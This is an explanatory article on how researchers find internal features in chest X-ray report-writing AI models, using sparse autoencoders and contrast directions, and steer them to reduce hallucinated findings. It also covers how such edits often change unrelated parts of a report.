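# Steering Clinical Report-Writing Models Through Their Internal Features

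## What does a report-writing model do, and what goes wrong in its reports?

A report-writing model is a vision-language model (an AI system that handles both images and text) that takes a medical image and writes the radiology report. Most such models work on chest X-rays, and their developers want radiologists to use the output as a first draft. The drafts contain errors, including hallucinations, which are fluent statements about the patient that the image does not support. Developers usually respond by changing the model's instructions (prompting) or training it further. In steering, a newer approach, researchers find a direction in the model's internal activations that seems to represent a concept such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around a lung), then strengthen or weaken it while the model writes, without changing the model's weights. Nearly all clinical experiments with steering date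 from 2025 and 2026.

### The X-ray study and its report

A chest X-ray study includes a frontal image and often a lateral (side) one. It comes with text giving the indication (why a doctor ordered the exam), the technique (which views were taken) and the comparison (which earlier studies the radiologist consulted). The radiologist then writes two main sections, the findings and the impression. The findings section describes what the images show. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* that it covers normal structures as well as disease and devices such as tubes, with their location, severity and any change since earlier exams. The impression is shorter and gives the conclusion that the treating doctor acts on.

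In *RadRef*, Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) reproduce a real example from a patient with worsening breathlessness and fever. The radiologist's findings listed an implanted port, signs of old chest surgery, thickened pleura with perhaps a small effusion, an enlarged heart and a new patchy opacity at the base of the left lung. The impression put the opacity first, as a concern for pneumonia.

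Most report-writing models produce only the findings. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 29 models on the ReXrank leaderboard that compete at writing findings and nine that compete at writing both sections.

### From image to text

MAIRA-2, an open model from Microsoft, is a good example because researchers have since steered it. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues built it from an image encoder, an adapter and a language decoder (*MAIRA-2*, 2024).

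The encoder takes an image of 518 by 518 pixels and cuts it into squares 14 pixels wide, which makes 37 rows of 37. For each square it outputs a list of numbers, called a visual token, so one X-ray becomes 1,369 visual tokens. The adapter, a small four-layer network, converts these lists into the same form as the decoder's word inputs. The decoder, a language model with 7 billion parameters, receives the visual tokens and the text tokens (words or pieces of words) in one sequence. With up to three images and the accompanying text, the sequence averages 3,358 tokens, according to *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025).

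Inside the decoder, each token travels through 32 layers as a list of 4,096 numbers. At every layer the model computes an update from that token's list and the lists of the tokens before it, and adds the update on:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update

The list h at a given layer is the token's hidden state, and the running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the decoder turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and starts again. A report of sixty words takes at least sixty rounds, and each round depends on both the image and the words already written. For example, after "small right pleural", the word "effusion" is very likely whatever the X-ray shows.

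Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer computes its update. The weights stay the same after training, while hidden states differ with each patient and each word. Bannur and colleagues froze the image encoder, meaning they held its weights fixed, while they trained the adapter and the decoder. Steering keeps all the weights frozen and changes only the hidden states.

Researchers don't yet know how much of the information in an image reaches the report. In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout averaged all 1,369 visual tokens of a similar model, their own version of LLaVA-Rad, into a single token, and performance stayed at the baseline. They infer that the model relies more on a coarse summary of the image than on fine spatial detail. That seems plausible, but an encoder can mix information from many squares into each token,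 so an average may preserve more detail than it appears to.

### Five kinds of error

In an invented case with one frontal image and no earlier study, the radiologist writes, "Moderate left pleural effusion. Patchy opacity at the right lung base. Nodule in the left upper lobe. Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax." The model writes, "Small left pleural effusion, unchanged from the prior study. Patchy opacity at the left lung base. Small right pneumothorax. Heart size is normal."

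| Error | In the example | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | A pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) | An unnecessary chest tube |
| Missing finding | No mention of the nodule | No follow-up of a possible cancer |
| Wrong location | Opacity in the left lung, not the right | Later checks on the wrong lung |
| Wrong severity | "Small" for a moderate effusion | Late drainage |
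| Invented comparison | "Unchanged from the prior study" | A new effusion passes for an old, stable one |

Wang and Li (2026) give the chest tube example in *HalluCXR*, and they also point out that leaving an effusion out of a report could delay its drainage.

A single report can contain several of these errors. For the feverish patient above, MAIRA-2 left out both the effusion and the new opacity, the most important finding. It also described a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest) and attributed changes in the lungs to radiation treatment, which the radiologist's report does not mention.

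Models invent comparisons with earlier images because radiologists compare constantly, so the training reports are full of words like "unchanged" and "persistent". When Bannur and colleagues trained a version of MAIRA-2 without earlier studies or the comparison section, it mentioned comparisons in close to 75% of its reports, about the same rate as in the dataset. Newer systems still make this error. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) includes a hand-picked case in which the model described three findings as unchanged although it had no earlier image.

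### How common the errors are

Wang and Li ran one of the larger error counts. They drew 856 frontal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of images and reports from a single institution, and sorted them into four groups, from normal images to images with four or more findings. In three separate prompts per image, they asked six models to describe all the findings, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and give a differential diagnosis (a list of possible explanations). This produced 15,408 outputs. A keyword program compared each output with 12 disease labels that software had extracted from the radiologist's report.

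Between 61.9% and 82.3% of outputs contained at least one hallucination, depending on the model. On the open-ended prompt, which was the closest to report writing, the range was 79.1% to 97.2%.

These rates do not apply directly to report-writing models. Wang and Li count omissions as hallucinations, though many people would not. None of the six models specialises in writing radiology reports, and one, BiomedCLIP, only matches images to a fixed list of labels. The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, now have successors.

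The pattern of errors is likely to outlast the rates. Models most often invented the common findings: lung opacity, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart. They most often missed rare ones, including 71.2% of pneumothoraces and 75.0% of fractures. Normal images drew the most dangerous errors: 51.9% received the top severity rating there, against 27.4% to 43.8% in the other groups. The differential-diagnosis prompt may have inflated that figure, since it invites speculation even when there is nothing to explain. (Wang and Li also tested remedies, among them narrower prompts.)

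Specialised models do better, but how much better depends on the model and the measure. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had five medical models write reports for 478 emergency patients. Three thoracic radiologists rated these reports and the originals without knowing the source of each. The study used a narrower definition of hallucination, counting only content that nobody could derive from a single frontal image, such as a measurement or a comparison with an earlier scan. The radiologists marked hallucinations in 17.4% of ratings for MAIRA-2, 12.3% for MedVersa, 11.0% for Lingshu, 5.4% for MedGemma and 0.3% for AIRead, a commercial model. The rate of unacceptable, clinically significant misses was 5.3% for AIRead and 24.5% for MAIRA-2.

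The figure for the radiologists' own reports was 13.9%. That is a weak benchmark because the reports had a median length of five words, and many came from residents or from specialists covering extra shifts during a strike. The two senior authors also list an affiliation with AIRead's maker.

MAIRA-X, a successor to MAIRA-2, has come closest to matching radiologists working under normal conditions. Sharma and colleagues trained it on 2.4 million studies from the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists reviewed its reports, with three reviews for each of the 561 studies in the analysis. They found critical errors in 4.6% of the model's reports and 3.0% of the radiologists' original reports. The gap was larger for omissions, at 12.7% against 8.0%. The test patients came from the same hospital system as the training data, so the model could well perform worse elsewhere.

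*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for ten publicly tested chest X-ray models. Its program matches the findings in each generated report with those in the radiologist's report. On MIMIC-CXR, the best model, CheXagent-2, made 2.08 clinically significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for a fixed template that calls every patient normal without using the image. Only three of the ten models beat the template on that dataset, and the best models recovered only about half of the significant findings.

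Different models and patients must explain part of the gap between 4.6% of reports and two errors in every report, but I think different ways of counting errors explain a good deal of it. The Mayo radiologists marked what they would correct and ignored style. The matching program compares two texts and counts every difference it rates as significant.

### How researchers count errors

Radiologists' time is expensive, so most experiments rely on automatic scores that compare the generated report with a reference report, the one a radiologist wrote for the same study. GREEN is the score that matters most for what follows. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to compare the two reports and list the matched findings and the errors. It sorts the errors into six types: the five in the table above, plus leaving out a comparison that the reference makes. It also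 separates clinically significant errors, the ones that could change a medical decision, from the rest. The score is

GREEN = M / (M + sum of errors)

where M is the number of matched findings and the sum covers only clinically significant errors. With no matches, the score is 0; with matches and no significant errors, it is 1. In the invented case, one match (the normal heart) and five significant errors would give 1/6, or about 0.17. Because M appears above and below the line, GREEN can rise while the number of errors rises too.

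Three older scores also turn up in the steering experiments:

- CheXbert F1, or CheXpert label F1, extracts up to 14 standard disease labels from each report and measures their overlap. (F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the reference's labels that it found.)
- RadGraph F1 does the same for anatomical structures, observations and the links between them.
- RadCliQ blends several such scores to predict how many errors a radiologist would count, so a lower value is better.

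None of these measures can be more exact than the radiologists they imitate, who disagree with each other. Ostmeier and colleagues found that when six radiologists counted significant errors in the same 200 pairs of reports, any two radiologists' counts differed by an average of 0.83 errors per report. The GREEN model's counts differed from those of individual radiologists by an average of 1.02.

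A report's score also depends on how the reference report is worded. Jeong and colleagues rewrote reference reports in other styles that radiologists use, and had radiologists check that the clinical meaning stayed the same. In one example, a generated report that missed an old granuloma (a small, healed nodule) but was right about the normal findings scored 0.833 on GREEN. When the reference summed up the same normal findings in a more general phrase, GREEN counted no matches and the score fell to 0. Rewording the references can also change which model ranks higher. Under RadCliQ, the model Libra scored better than CheXOne on the original references but worse on 6 of 12 rewritten sets.

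Reference reports also omit findings. If the X-ray in the invented case showed an old rib fracture that the radiologist had not bothered to mention, a model that correctly reported it would be marked as making a false finding. Corbière and colleagues acknowledge that an unsupported claim in their own counts may be a true finding that the radiologist omitted. In nearly all of this research, therefore, "false finding" means a finding that the reference report does not contain. Schwartz and colleagues point out that when the model's report and the reference report both miss the same abnormality, comparing the texts does not reveal the error.

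Checking reports against the image would avoid both problems, at least in principle. Schwartz and colleagues asked two radiologists to do this for 200 reports, half of them written by models. The radiologists agreed poorly on the number of errors, and the reliability of a single radiologist's count was 0.21, where 1 is perfect.

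## How is an internal feature found, and how is it changed?

Steering requires a direction in the model's hidden states and a rule for moving the hidden states along it. A direction is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. One way to find a direction is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which produces thousands of candidates. Researchers must then work out what each one means. The other way is to pick a concept first and compare hidden states on examples with and without it.

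### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a hidden state rarely stands for a single concept. The same number might rise for pacemakers, for rib fractures and for the word "unchanged". According to the superposition hypothesis, the usual explanation, a network stores many more concepts than its hidden state has numbers, so each concept gets a direction and the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

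An SAE is a small network that tries to recover the separate directions. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the hidden state h into z, a much longer list with one value per feature. The decoder turns z into ĥ, a reconstruction of h. The matrices W and the constants b come from training. Written out, the decoder computes

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

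where d₁ is the first column of W_dec. That column is the direction of feature 1, and z₁ measures how active the feature is on this token.

Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ while the report-writing model stays frozen. The function σ keeps most of z at zero. Without that limit, an SAE with more features than h has entries could copy h perfectly without separating it into meaningful features. Early SAEs penalized large values in z, which also shrank the useful ones. The Top-K rule avoids this by keeping the K largest values and setting the others to zero. With K = 2, the list (0.2, 3.1, 0.9, 1.5) becomes (0, 3.1, 0, 1.5).

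Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, trained Top-K SAEs on hidden states from RadVLM, a chest X-ray model with 36 layers, using only 3,000 studies. Each SAE had 32,768 features and K = 64, so at most 64 features (one in 512) were active on any token. At the layers they later steered, between 77% and 85% of the features never became active, possibly in part because the sample was small.

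Bouzid and colleagues trained their SAE on MAIRA-2 with BatchTopK, a looser version of the rule. It fixes the average number of active features across a batch of tokens, so a token that carries more information can use more features than a comma. Their SAE had 16,384 features, with an average of 256 active per token. A dictionary four times as large reconstructed the hidden states better, but they rejected it partly because a language model would have had to label every feature.

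They also used a nested design, the Matryoshka SAE, which addresses a problem with large dictionaries. Given enough room, an ordinary SAE tends to split a concept such as pleural effusion into many narrow features (small left effusions, effusions after surgery), and no single feature then covers the concept. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct h several times over, using only the first m features each time:

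loss = sum over m of ‖h − (W_dec[1…m] z[1…m] + b_dec)‖²

If m takes the values 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192, the first 128 features must produce a passable reconstruction alone, so they learn broad concepts, and the later ones fill in detail. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used these sizes on CT and MRI images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* and found roughly this pattern. For one of their two image encoders, the median feature was active on about 40,000 images in the smallest group and about 1,200 at the deepest level.

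### How a feature gets its label

Training gives each feature a number but no name, so Bouzid and colleagues had GPT-4o write the names. For each feature, they collected 50 text examples, half that activated it strongly and half that didn't activate it at all, and asked the model how the two halves differed. They left out the X-rays because they doubted that GPT-4o could read them reliably.

To score a label, they gave it to a language model along with 200 new examples and asked which ones would activate the feature. Detection F1 summarises the answers:

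F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of activating examples that get a "yes". Suppose 100 of the 200 examples activate the feature, and the judge gives a "yes" to 120, 90 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82.

Of the 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. Bouzid and colleagues treat 0.5 as the level of guessing, but that bar should arguably be higher, because a judge who said yes to everything would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. Vague labels push a judge toward saying yes, which fits with recall being consistently higher than precision. The best labels are specific, such as one about placing or removing chest tubes, which scored 0.96. By contrast, 17 features got nearly the same label, about comparing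 current and prior images, and scored 0.50.

Even a high score shows little about what a feature does when it is weakly active, because the activating examples came from the top fifth of each feature's range. A label also describes when a feature turns on, which depends on the encoder, whereas steering uses the feature's decoder column. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) draws this distinction, treating the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. A feature that detects effusions well may not make the model write about them, and Bouzid and colleagues had mixed success when they steered with their best-labelled features.

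### Contrast directions

A contrast direction needs no SAE and no labelling, since the researcher chooses the concept at the start. Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, built theirs for pneumonia. They showed a model 30 X-rays with pneumonia and 30 normal ones, each with the same question, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

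d = mean(h with pneumonia) − mean(h without)

They then scaled d to length 1. Because the question was identical each time, the difference had to come from the images. It could still include anything else that separated the two groups, such as how sick the patients were or how the hospital took the pictures. A second version used 30 statements that pneumonia was present and 30 that it was absent. That raises a different worry, that the direction might partly mean "yes". To check, they built a third direction from affirmative and negative answers that had nothing to do with pneumonia. (These models answered a yes-or-no question and did not write reports.)

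The other common method uses a principal component. Researchers match the examples in pairs, subtract one hidden state from the other in each pair, and find the line along which these differences have the largest total squared length. This line is close to the mean difference when the pairs agree, but an unusual pair can dominate it when they don't. For example, three pairs with differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a mean of (1, 1), which weights both coordinates equally. Their first principal component, computed without subtracting the mean, points along (0.38, 0.92), mostly towards the odd pair. A principal component also has no inherent sign, so researchers need labelled examples to tell which direction along the line corresponds to more pneumonia.

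### Finding features by switching them off

Researchers trying to reduce errors want to know which features cause them, and may not care what those features mean. Searching for features that are active when the report is bad can turn up features that don't cause the errors. Very sick patients have more findings, so their reports contain more errors, and a "pleural effusion" feature that works correctly would be active in many of them.

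Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used that shortcut only to narrow the field. At each of four layers they kept about 500 features whose average activity differed most between the reports with the most GREEN errors and those with the fewest. Then they ran a causal screen. They switched off one feature, had RadVLM write 100 validation reports again, and counted the errors of each type. For each feature and error type they calculated

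Δ = mean over reports of (errors with the feature off − errors with the feature on)

If Δ is negative, the model made fewer errors without the feature, so the feature is a candidate to suppress. If Δ is positive, the feature seems to prevent errors and is a candidate to boost. Screening 500 features on 100 reports each requires generating 50,000 reports per layer. The screen took about 20 hours of GPU time, which was most of the compute for the whole method.

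Many features had opposite effects on different types of error. Switching off feature 1925 at layer 16 increased missing findings by 0.37 per report but reduced location errors by 0.08. Switching off feature 2541 reduced missing findings by 0.09 but increased false findings by 0.14. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues therefore ranked the features separately for each error type.

The screen is an intervention, so it is better evidence than a correlation, but 100 reports is a small sample. A Δ of −0.09 means nine fewer errors in 100 reports. With 500 features and four error types per layer, some features will reach the top of a list by chance.

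At layer 24, switching off 494 of the 500 features increased false findings. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues interpret such patterns as a sign that the layers have different functions. It seems unlikely, though, that almost every candidate feature at one layer protects against false findings. The screen compares the results for every feature with the same 100 unedited reports, so if those reports happened to contain few false findings, nearly every feature would look protective. Repeating the screen on a second set of reports would help distinguish between the two explanations.

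### Three ways to write the edit

Once researchers have a direction, the simplest edit adds it to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αd

The steering strength α sets the size of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way. Bouzid and colleagues used the decoder column of one feature as d, and Farina and colleagues used their contrast direction.

With an SAE, researchers can also edit the feature values themselves. They encode h as z, change some of the values to get z′, and decode. One rule blends the edited reconstruction into the hidden state:

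h′ = (1 − α)h + α dec(z′)

At α = 1 this is full replacement. The drawback is that the reconstruction is never exact, so the rule also brings in the SAE's errors. The third rule adds only the difference that the edit makes:

h′ = h + α[dec(z′) − dec(z)]

For example, suppose h = (2.0, 1.0) and the SAE has two features, one for each coordinate. The SAE reconstructs h as (1.8, 0.9), leaving an error of (0.2, 0.1). We want to switch off the second feature.

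| Rule | Result if nothing is edited | Result with the second feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | (1.8, 0.9) | (1.8, 0) |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | (1.9, 0.95) | (1.9, 0.5) |
| Difference, α = 1 | (2.0, 1.0) | (2.0, 0.1) |
| Difference, α = 0.5 | (2.0, 1.0) | (2.0, 0.55) |

Full replacement changes the hidden state even when nobody has edited a feature, and it disturbs the first coordinate, which is unrelated to the target. The difference rule leaves the first coordinate unchanged and keeps what the SAE failed to capture. However, the 0.1 that remains in the second coordinate might be part of the concept that the researcher wanted to remove.

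The two SAE rules behaved very differently in RadVLM. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried blending first, but the reports deteriorated sharply once α reached 0.25, so they switched to the difference rule.

Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, the difference rule amounts to adding vectors whose strength varies by token. Switching off feature j subtracts α z_j d_j. If the feature is inactive on a token, z_j is zero and the edit leaves the token unchanged. Adding a fixed vector, by contrast, changes the token even when the feature is inactive. In the example, adding −0.9 times the second direction to a token at (2.0, 0) would move it to (2.0, −0.9), although there was nothing to remove. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues boosted a feature by doubling its value. Since twice zero is still zero, this edit can amplify a finding that is weakly represented in the model but cannot directly switch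 on an inactive feature.

The final recipe for RadVLM combined the top features to suppress and the top features to boost at four layers, and suppressed any feature that appeared on both lists. The strength was 0.2, so at each layer a suppressed feature lost a fifth of its value and a boosted one gained a fifth.

### Layer, strength and token position

The same push can be large at one layer and negligible at another, because hidden states grow as each layer adds to the residual stream. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured the average length (the norm) of the hidden states in RadVLM. The last column below compares a push of length 10 with these averages.

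| Layer | Average length of h | Push of length 10, relative to h |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31 | 32% |
| 16 | 49 | 20% |
| 24 | 128 | 8% |
| 28 | 244 | 4% |
| 35 | 1,412 | 0.7% |

They steered at layers 8, 16, 20 and 24 together, which worked better on 200 validation reports than steering at any single layer. Their reasons for avoiding the other layers are less convincing. They say the SAEs reconstruct the earliest layers poorly, but they measured a higher cosine similarity between reconstructions and originals at layers 0 and 4 (0.99) than at the steered layers (0.97 to 0.985). They also argue that a fixed-size push has little effect on the huge hidden states near the output. That is true of an added vector, but the difference rule edits the hidden state using feature values, which should grow with it.

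Earlier work with language models suggested that middle layers hold the most abstract concepts, so Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 at layer 15 of 32. They tried strengths from 1 to 100 and settled on 10 and −10, which clearly changed the text but kept it coherent. The average hidden state at that layer has a length of about 22. If the decoder column has length 1, as is usual, the added vector has length 10, nearly half that of the hidden state.

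Farina and colleagues searched more systematically. They tested all 45 combinations of five depths and nine strengths, from 1 to 500, on 100 images and picked the best. The chosen strengths varied widely between models. They attribute this partly to differences in the size of the hidden states, and they warn against using one model's setting on another.

Uneven strengths also make it hard to compare steering methods. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in general language models in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They computed the values of one group of SAE features in a Llama model in two ways, with the SAE's own encoder and with a direct mathematical fit. They then used each set of values to make an edit meant to change the model's next word from "is" to "are", or the reverse.

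The encoder's edit succeeded on 175 of 304 inputs. When Zhang and colleagues gave the other edit the same length, it failed on 11 of those 175 and succeeded on one input where the encoder's edit had failed. When they instead scaled it to change the model's output probabilities by the same amount, the two edits had the same outcome on all 304 inputs. Scaling by output has a built-in advantage because it uses the model's outputs on the test inputs. Still, "at equal strength" can mean at least these two things, and the choice can determine whether an edit appears to work.

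Researchers must also choose which tokens to edit. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues edited each token as RadVLM generated it. Bouzid and colleagues added their vector to every token, including the visual tokens and the rest of the prompt. This also changed the hidden states that represent the image and the doctor's question, which later tokens draw on. They had trained the SAE on only the last visual token of each image, so they were applying its direction to kinds of tokens it had not been trained on. Farina and colleagues similarly computed a direction at the last prompt token and added it at every position.

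### Features on the image side

All of these edits take place in the language decoder. An SAE can also work on the image encoder, before the model starts writing, as in the first use of SAEs for radiology reports. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the one token in a chest X-ray encoder's output that summarises the whole image. Their system, SAE-Rad, has 49,152 features, of which 13.6 are active per image on average. Together, the active features explain 84.3% of the variation in the summary token.

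SAE-Rad writes reports without training a language model on X-rays. For each feature, Abdulaal and colleagues found the ten images that activated it most and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet what the radiology reports for those images had in common. Claude's answer became the feature's description. For a new X-ray, the system looks up the descriptions of the active features, and Claude combines them into a findings section. A description can include anything the ten reports share, even if it isn't visible in the images.

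SAE-Rad's reports scored well below MAIRA-2's. On RadFact, in which a language model checks each sentence of the generated report against the reference report and vice versa, SAE-Rad had an F1 of 37.2 and MAIRA-2 had 50.4. Abdulaal and colleagues quoted MAIRA-2's figure because they could not run the model. Copying the report of the most similar training image scored 30.0. Abdulaal and colleagues also write that SAE-Rad reached 89.9% of MAIRA-2's score on 14 standard disease labels, but the scores they list are 34.3 and 41.6, which is 82%. Some of the gap may come from the extra information MAIRA-2 receives. In a separate test, giving SAE-Rad the indication and earlier reports raised its RadFact F1 from 32.7 to 38.5.

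Abdulaal and colleagues also edited features, but to change generated X-rays rather than reports. They set the "pacemaker" or "enlarged heart" feature to a high value, decoded the result and passed it to an image generator they had trained to draw X-rays from summary tokens. A pacemaker appeared or the heart grew, and reversing the edit undid the change. The images suggest that the two features match their descriptions. They cover only those two features and don't show how the same edit would affect a report-writing model.

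Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, followed an edit through to the generated text in a general model. They put an SAE on the image encoder of LLaVA, which describes everyday photographs, and set one feature to a chosen value at every visual token, using full replacement. With a strongly negative value for "knife", LLaVA described a cutting board and strawberries but left out the knives. At intermediate values, it described the knives as wooden utensils. In another photograph, it described a laptop as a computer monitor before leaving it out. Partly suppressing a finding in an X-ray report could similarly produce a different diagnosis.

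Those two photographs are the only evidence on erasing concepts, since the measured test covered inserting them. Pach and colleagues showed LLaVA a blank white image, raised 1,000 features one at a time and asked for a one-word description. They measured how well the word matched the images that normally activate the feature. The average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259, where random pairs score 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283. Many features may not respond this well. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 10% to 15% of the neurons and features in a widely used image encoder were steerable.

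Clinical work on image features has since spread beyond chest X-rays, but most of it examines encoders without steering a report. In mammography, *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) found features that often lined up with the marked lesions, and others that revealed confounding factors in the model's decisions. Wesp and colleagues had a language model describe their CT and MRI features from the images, then had a second run of the same model pick the right description from five. It picked correctly for 83 of 100 features from one encoder and 70 of 100 from the other, but the test covered only the 100 most coherent features in each.

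The closest successor to SAE-Rad is for chest CT scans. In *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026) use the encoder's own 1,152 output numbers, or channels, instead of an SAE. For each of 18 findings, they pick the ten channels that best separate scans with the finding from scans without it. To write a report, they start from a standard report for a normal scan, delete the sentences that no longer apply and insert a stock sentence for each finding detected.

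The researchers also set each finding's ten channels to zero and measured how well the finding could still be detected from the encoder's output. The average AUROC (the chance that a scan with the finding scores higher than one without) fell by only 0.006, from about 0.79, although they describe the finding's score as collapsing. The ten channels are enough to detect a finding, but the other 1,142 contain nearly all of the same information, so editing only the ten would probably not hide the finding from a report-writing model.

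## Does changing a labelled feature change only the intended finding?

In the main test on a report-writing model, changing a labelled feature rarely changed only the intended finding. Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 with 67 labelled features, such as pleural effusion, pacemakers and rib fractures, and compared each steered report with the model's unsteered report. They call a change on-target if it concerns the labelled concept and off-target if it affects anything else in the report about the patient. Off-target changes were more common than on-target ones. Even the best feature changed its own concept without off-target changes in only 11.3% of reports.

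### How the test worked

To test steering at its best, Bouzid and colleagues began with the features whose labels had a detection F1 above 0.85. Early trials suggested that features that are often active in the training data steer better, so they added more of those by hand, some with scores as low as 0.72. Of the resulting 74 candidates, about 30 concern tubes, wires and traces of surgery. They then dropped features for low lung volumes and features that seem to respond to the input without influencing the output, such as one for a comparison section that reads "None".

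The researchers steered each feature once at strength 10 and once at −10 on all 7,906 studies in the validation set. This produced about 1.06 million steered reports, too many for radiologists to read, so GPT-4o judged them. For each one, it received the feature's label, the unsteered report and the steered report, and returned two scores from 0 to 1. The on-target score measures how far the report moved towards the concept, or away from it when the strength was −10. The off-target score measures how much the rest of the report changed. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to ignore rewording and reordering, and gave it ten worked examples of how to use the scale.

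Any score above 0.1 counted as a change. Each report therefore had only on-target change, only off-target change, both or neither.

Tests of steering in general language models are usually less demanding. A common procedure scores whether the intended concept appears, whether the text is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this doesn't explicitly test whether steering also brings in other concepts. A report could score well on all three measures even if it included an invented pneumothorax alongside the intended finding.

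### What happened to the reports

Across all features, about 35% of reports showed no change. Among the rest, most features produced mainly off-target changes. The highest share of purely on-target changes was 11.3%, from a feature for clear lungs with no effusion, pneumothorax, consolidation or edema. The pleural effusion feature produced both on-target and off-target changes in 27.4% of reports. Its purely on-target share was no higher than 11.3%, so it had any on-target effect in at most 39% of reports. Features for rib fractures, scoliosis and notifying a doctor by telephone changed unrelated content in more than half of reports and almost never affected their own concept.

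Bouzid and colleagues show the range of results with three cases, all at strength 10. In the cleanest case, the feature was labelled "Describing findings without comparison to prior images". The unsteered report described lung volumes as lower than before and the outlines of the heart and mediastinum as unchanged. In the steered report, the volumes were "low" and the outlines "unremarkable". The comparisons disappeared, the other findings stayed, and GPT-4o scored the edit 1.0 on-target and 0.0 off-target. However, the edit also changed the meaning of the heart finding, because a heart described as unchanged may still be enlarged, while "unremarkable" means it is normal.

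The second case used the effusion feature on a report that described a patchy opacity at the base of the left lung, possibly a developing infection, and no effusion. Steering added a small left effusion. It also changed the description of the opacity to "minimal streaky" and possibly atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), with infection not excluded. The scores were 1.0 and 0.2. Bouzid and colleagues point out that effusions and atelectasis often occur together, so the model may have added atelectasis because of the effusion. They don't think such correlations explain most off-target changes.

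In the third case, the feature was labelled "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery", with a detection F1 of 0.86. The patient had a small right effusion with a catheter in place, and the unsteered report ruled out a pneumothorax. The steered report added a right pneumothorax, a second effusion on the left and "tips" in the esophagus, but didn't mention a telephone call. It scored 0.1 on-target and 0.7 off-target. Radiologists phone about urgent findings, and a pneumothorax is often urgent, so the feature might represent urgency or the kind of patient who prompts a call. GPT-4o may have labelled it after the most obvious words in the text. That could explain the pneumothorax, but not the tips in the esophagus.

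The appendix has more examples, including these six:

| Feature and strength | What changed | On-target | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs, +10 | A new opacity that suggested pneumonia disappeared | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Congestion, enlarged heart or effusion, −10 | All three findings disappeared | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Pacemaker leads, +10 | A pacemaker appeared, and the end of a feeding tube moved from the stomach to the heart | 0.3 | 0.7 |
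| Pacemaker presence, −10 | The pacemaker stayed, but calcifications in the aorta disappeared | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Scoliosis, +10 | No scoliosis appeared, but "known sarcoidosis" and surgical wires did | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Tortuous aorta, −10 | The tortuous aorta stayed, lung scars and old granulomas disappeared, and the heart became borderline in size | 0.0 | 0.2 |

### What the scores leave out

The edits in the first two rows of the table have nearly perfect scores, but both could harm a patient. If the opacity was real, steering removed a possible pneumonia from the report. GPT-4o saw neither the X-ray nor the radiologist's report, so its on-target score measures whether the model did what the label describes, not whether the patient has the finding. An effusion added to the report of a patient without one is therefore both an on-target success and a false finding. Off-target changes are ambiguous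 too, since some may have corrected mistakes in the unsteered report. Comparing the steered and unsteered reports with the radiologist's would have helped to separate these cases.

The percentages also understate how well some features work, because steering can't add a finding that the report already contains or remove one that isn't there. Bouzid and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that it matters most for removal because most reports lack most concepts. If a device appears in 5% of reports, steering can remove it from 5% at most. The clear-lungs feature is limited in what it can add, because many reports already describe clear lungs. If 60% do, steering can add the finding only to the other 40%, and success in 11.3% of all reports would mean success in 28% of those. Success rates among the reports that steering could change would be more informative.

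The off-target rates are probably too high. In one worked example, the steered report leaves out an explicit "no focal consolidation" but still describes the lungs as clear. A doctor would learn nearly the same thing from either version, yet the off-target score is 0.2. The tortuous-aorta edit in the table also scored 0.2, although there the model dropped scars and granulomas and changed the reported heart size. Both scores are above the 0.1 threshold, so both edits count equally as off-target changes. According to Bouzid and colleagues, the rates are also inflated because the judge reported a large off-target change when the unsteered report was vague ("No significant interval change") and the steered one was detailed.

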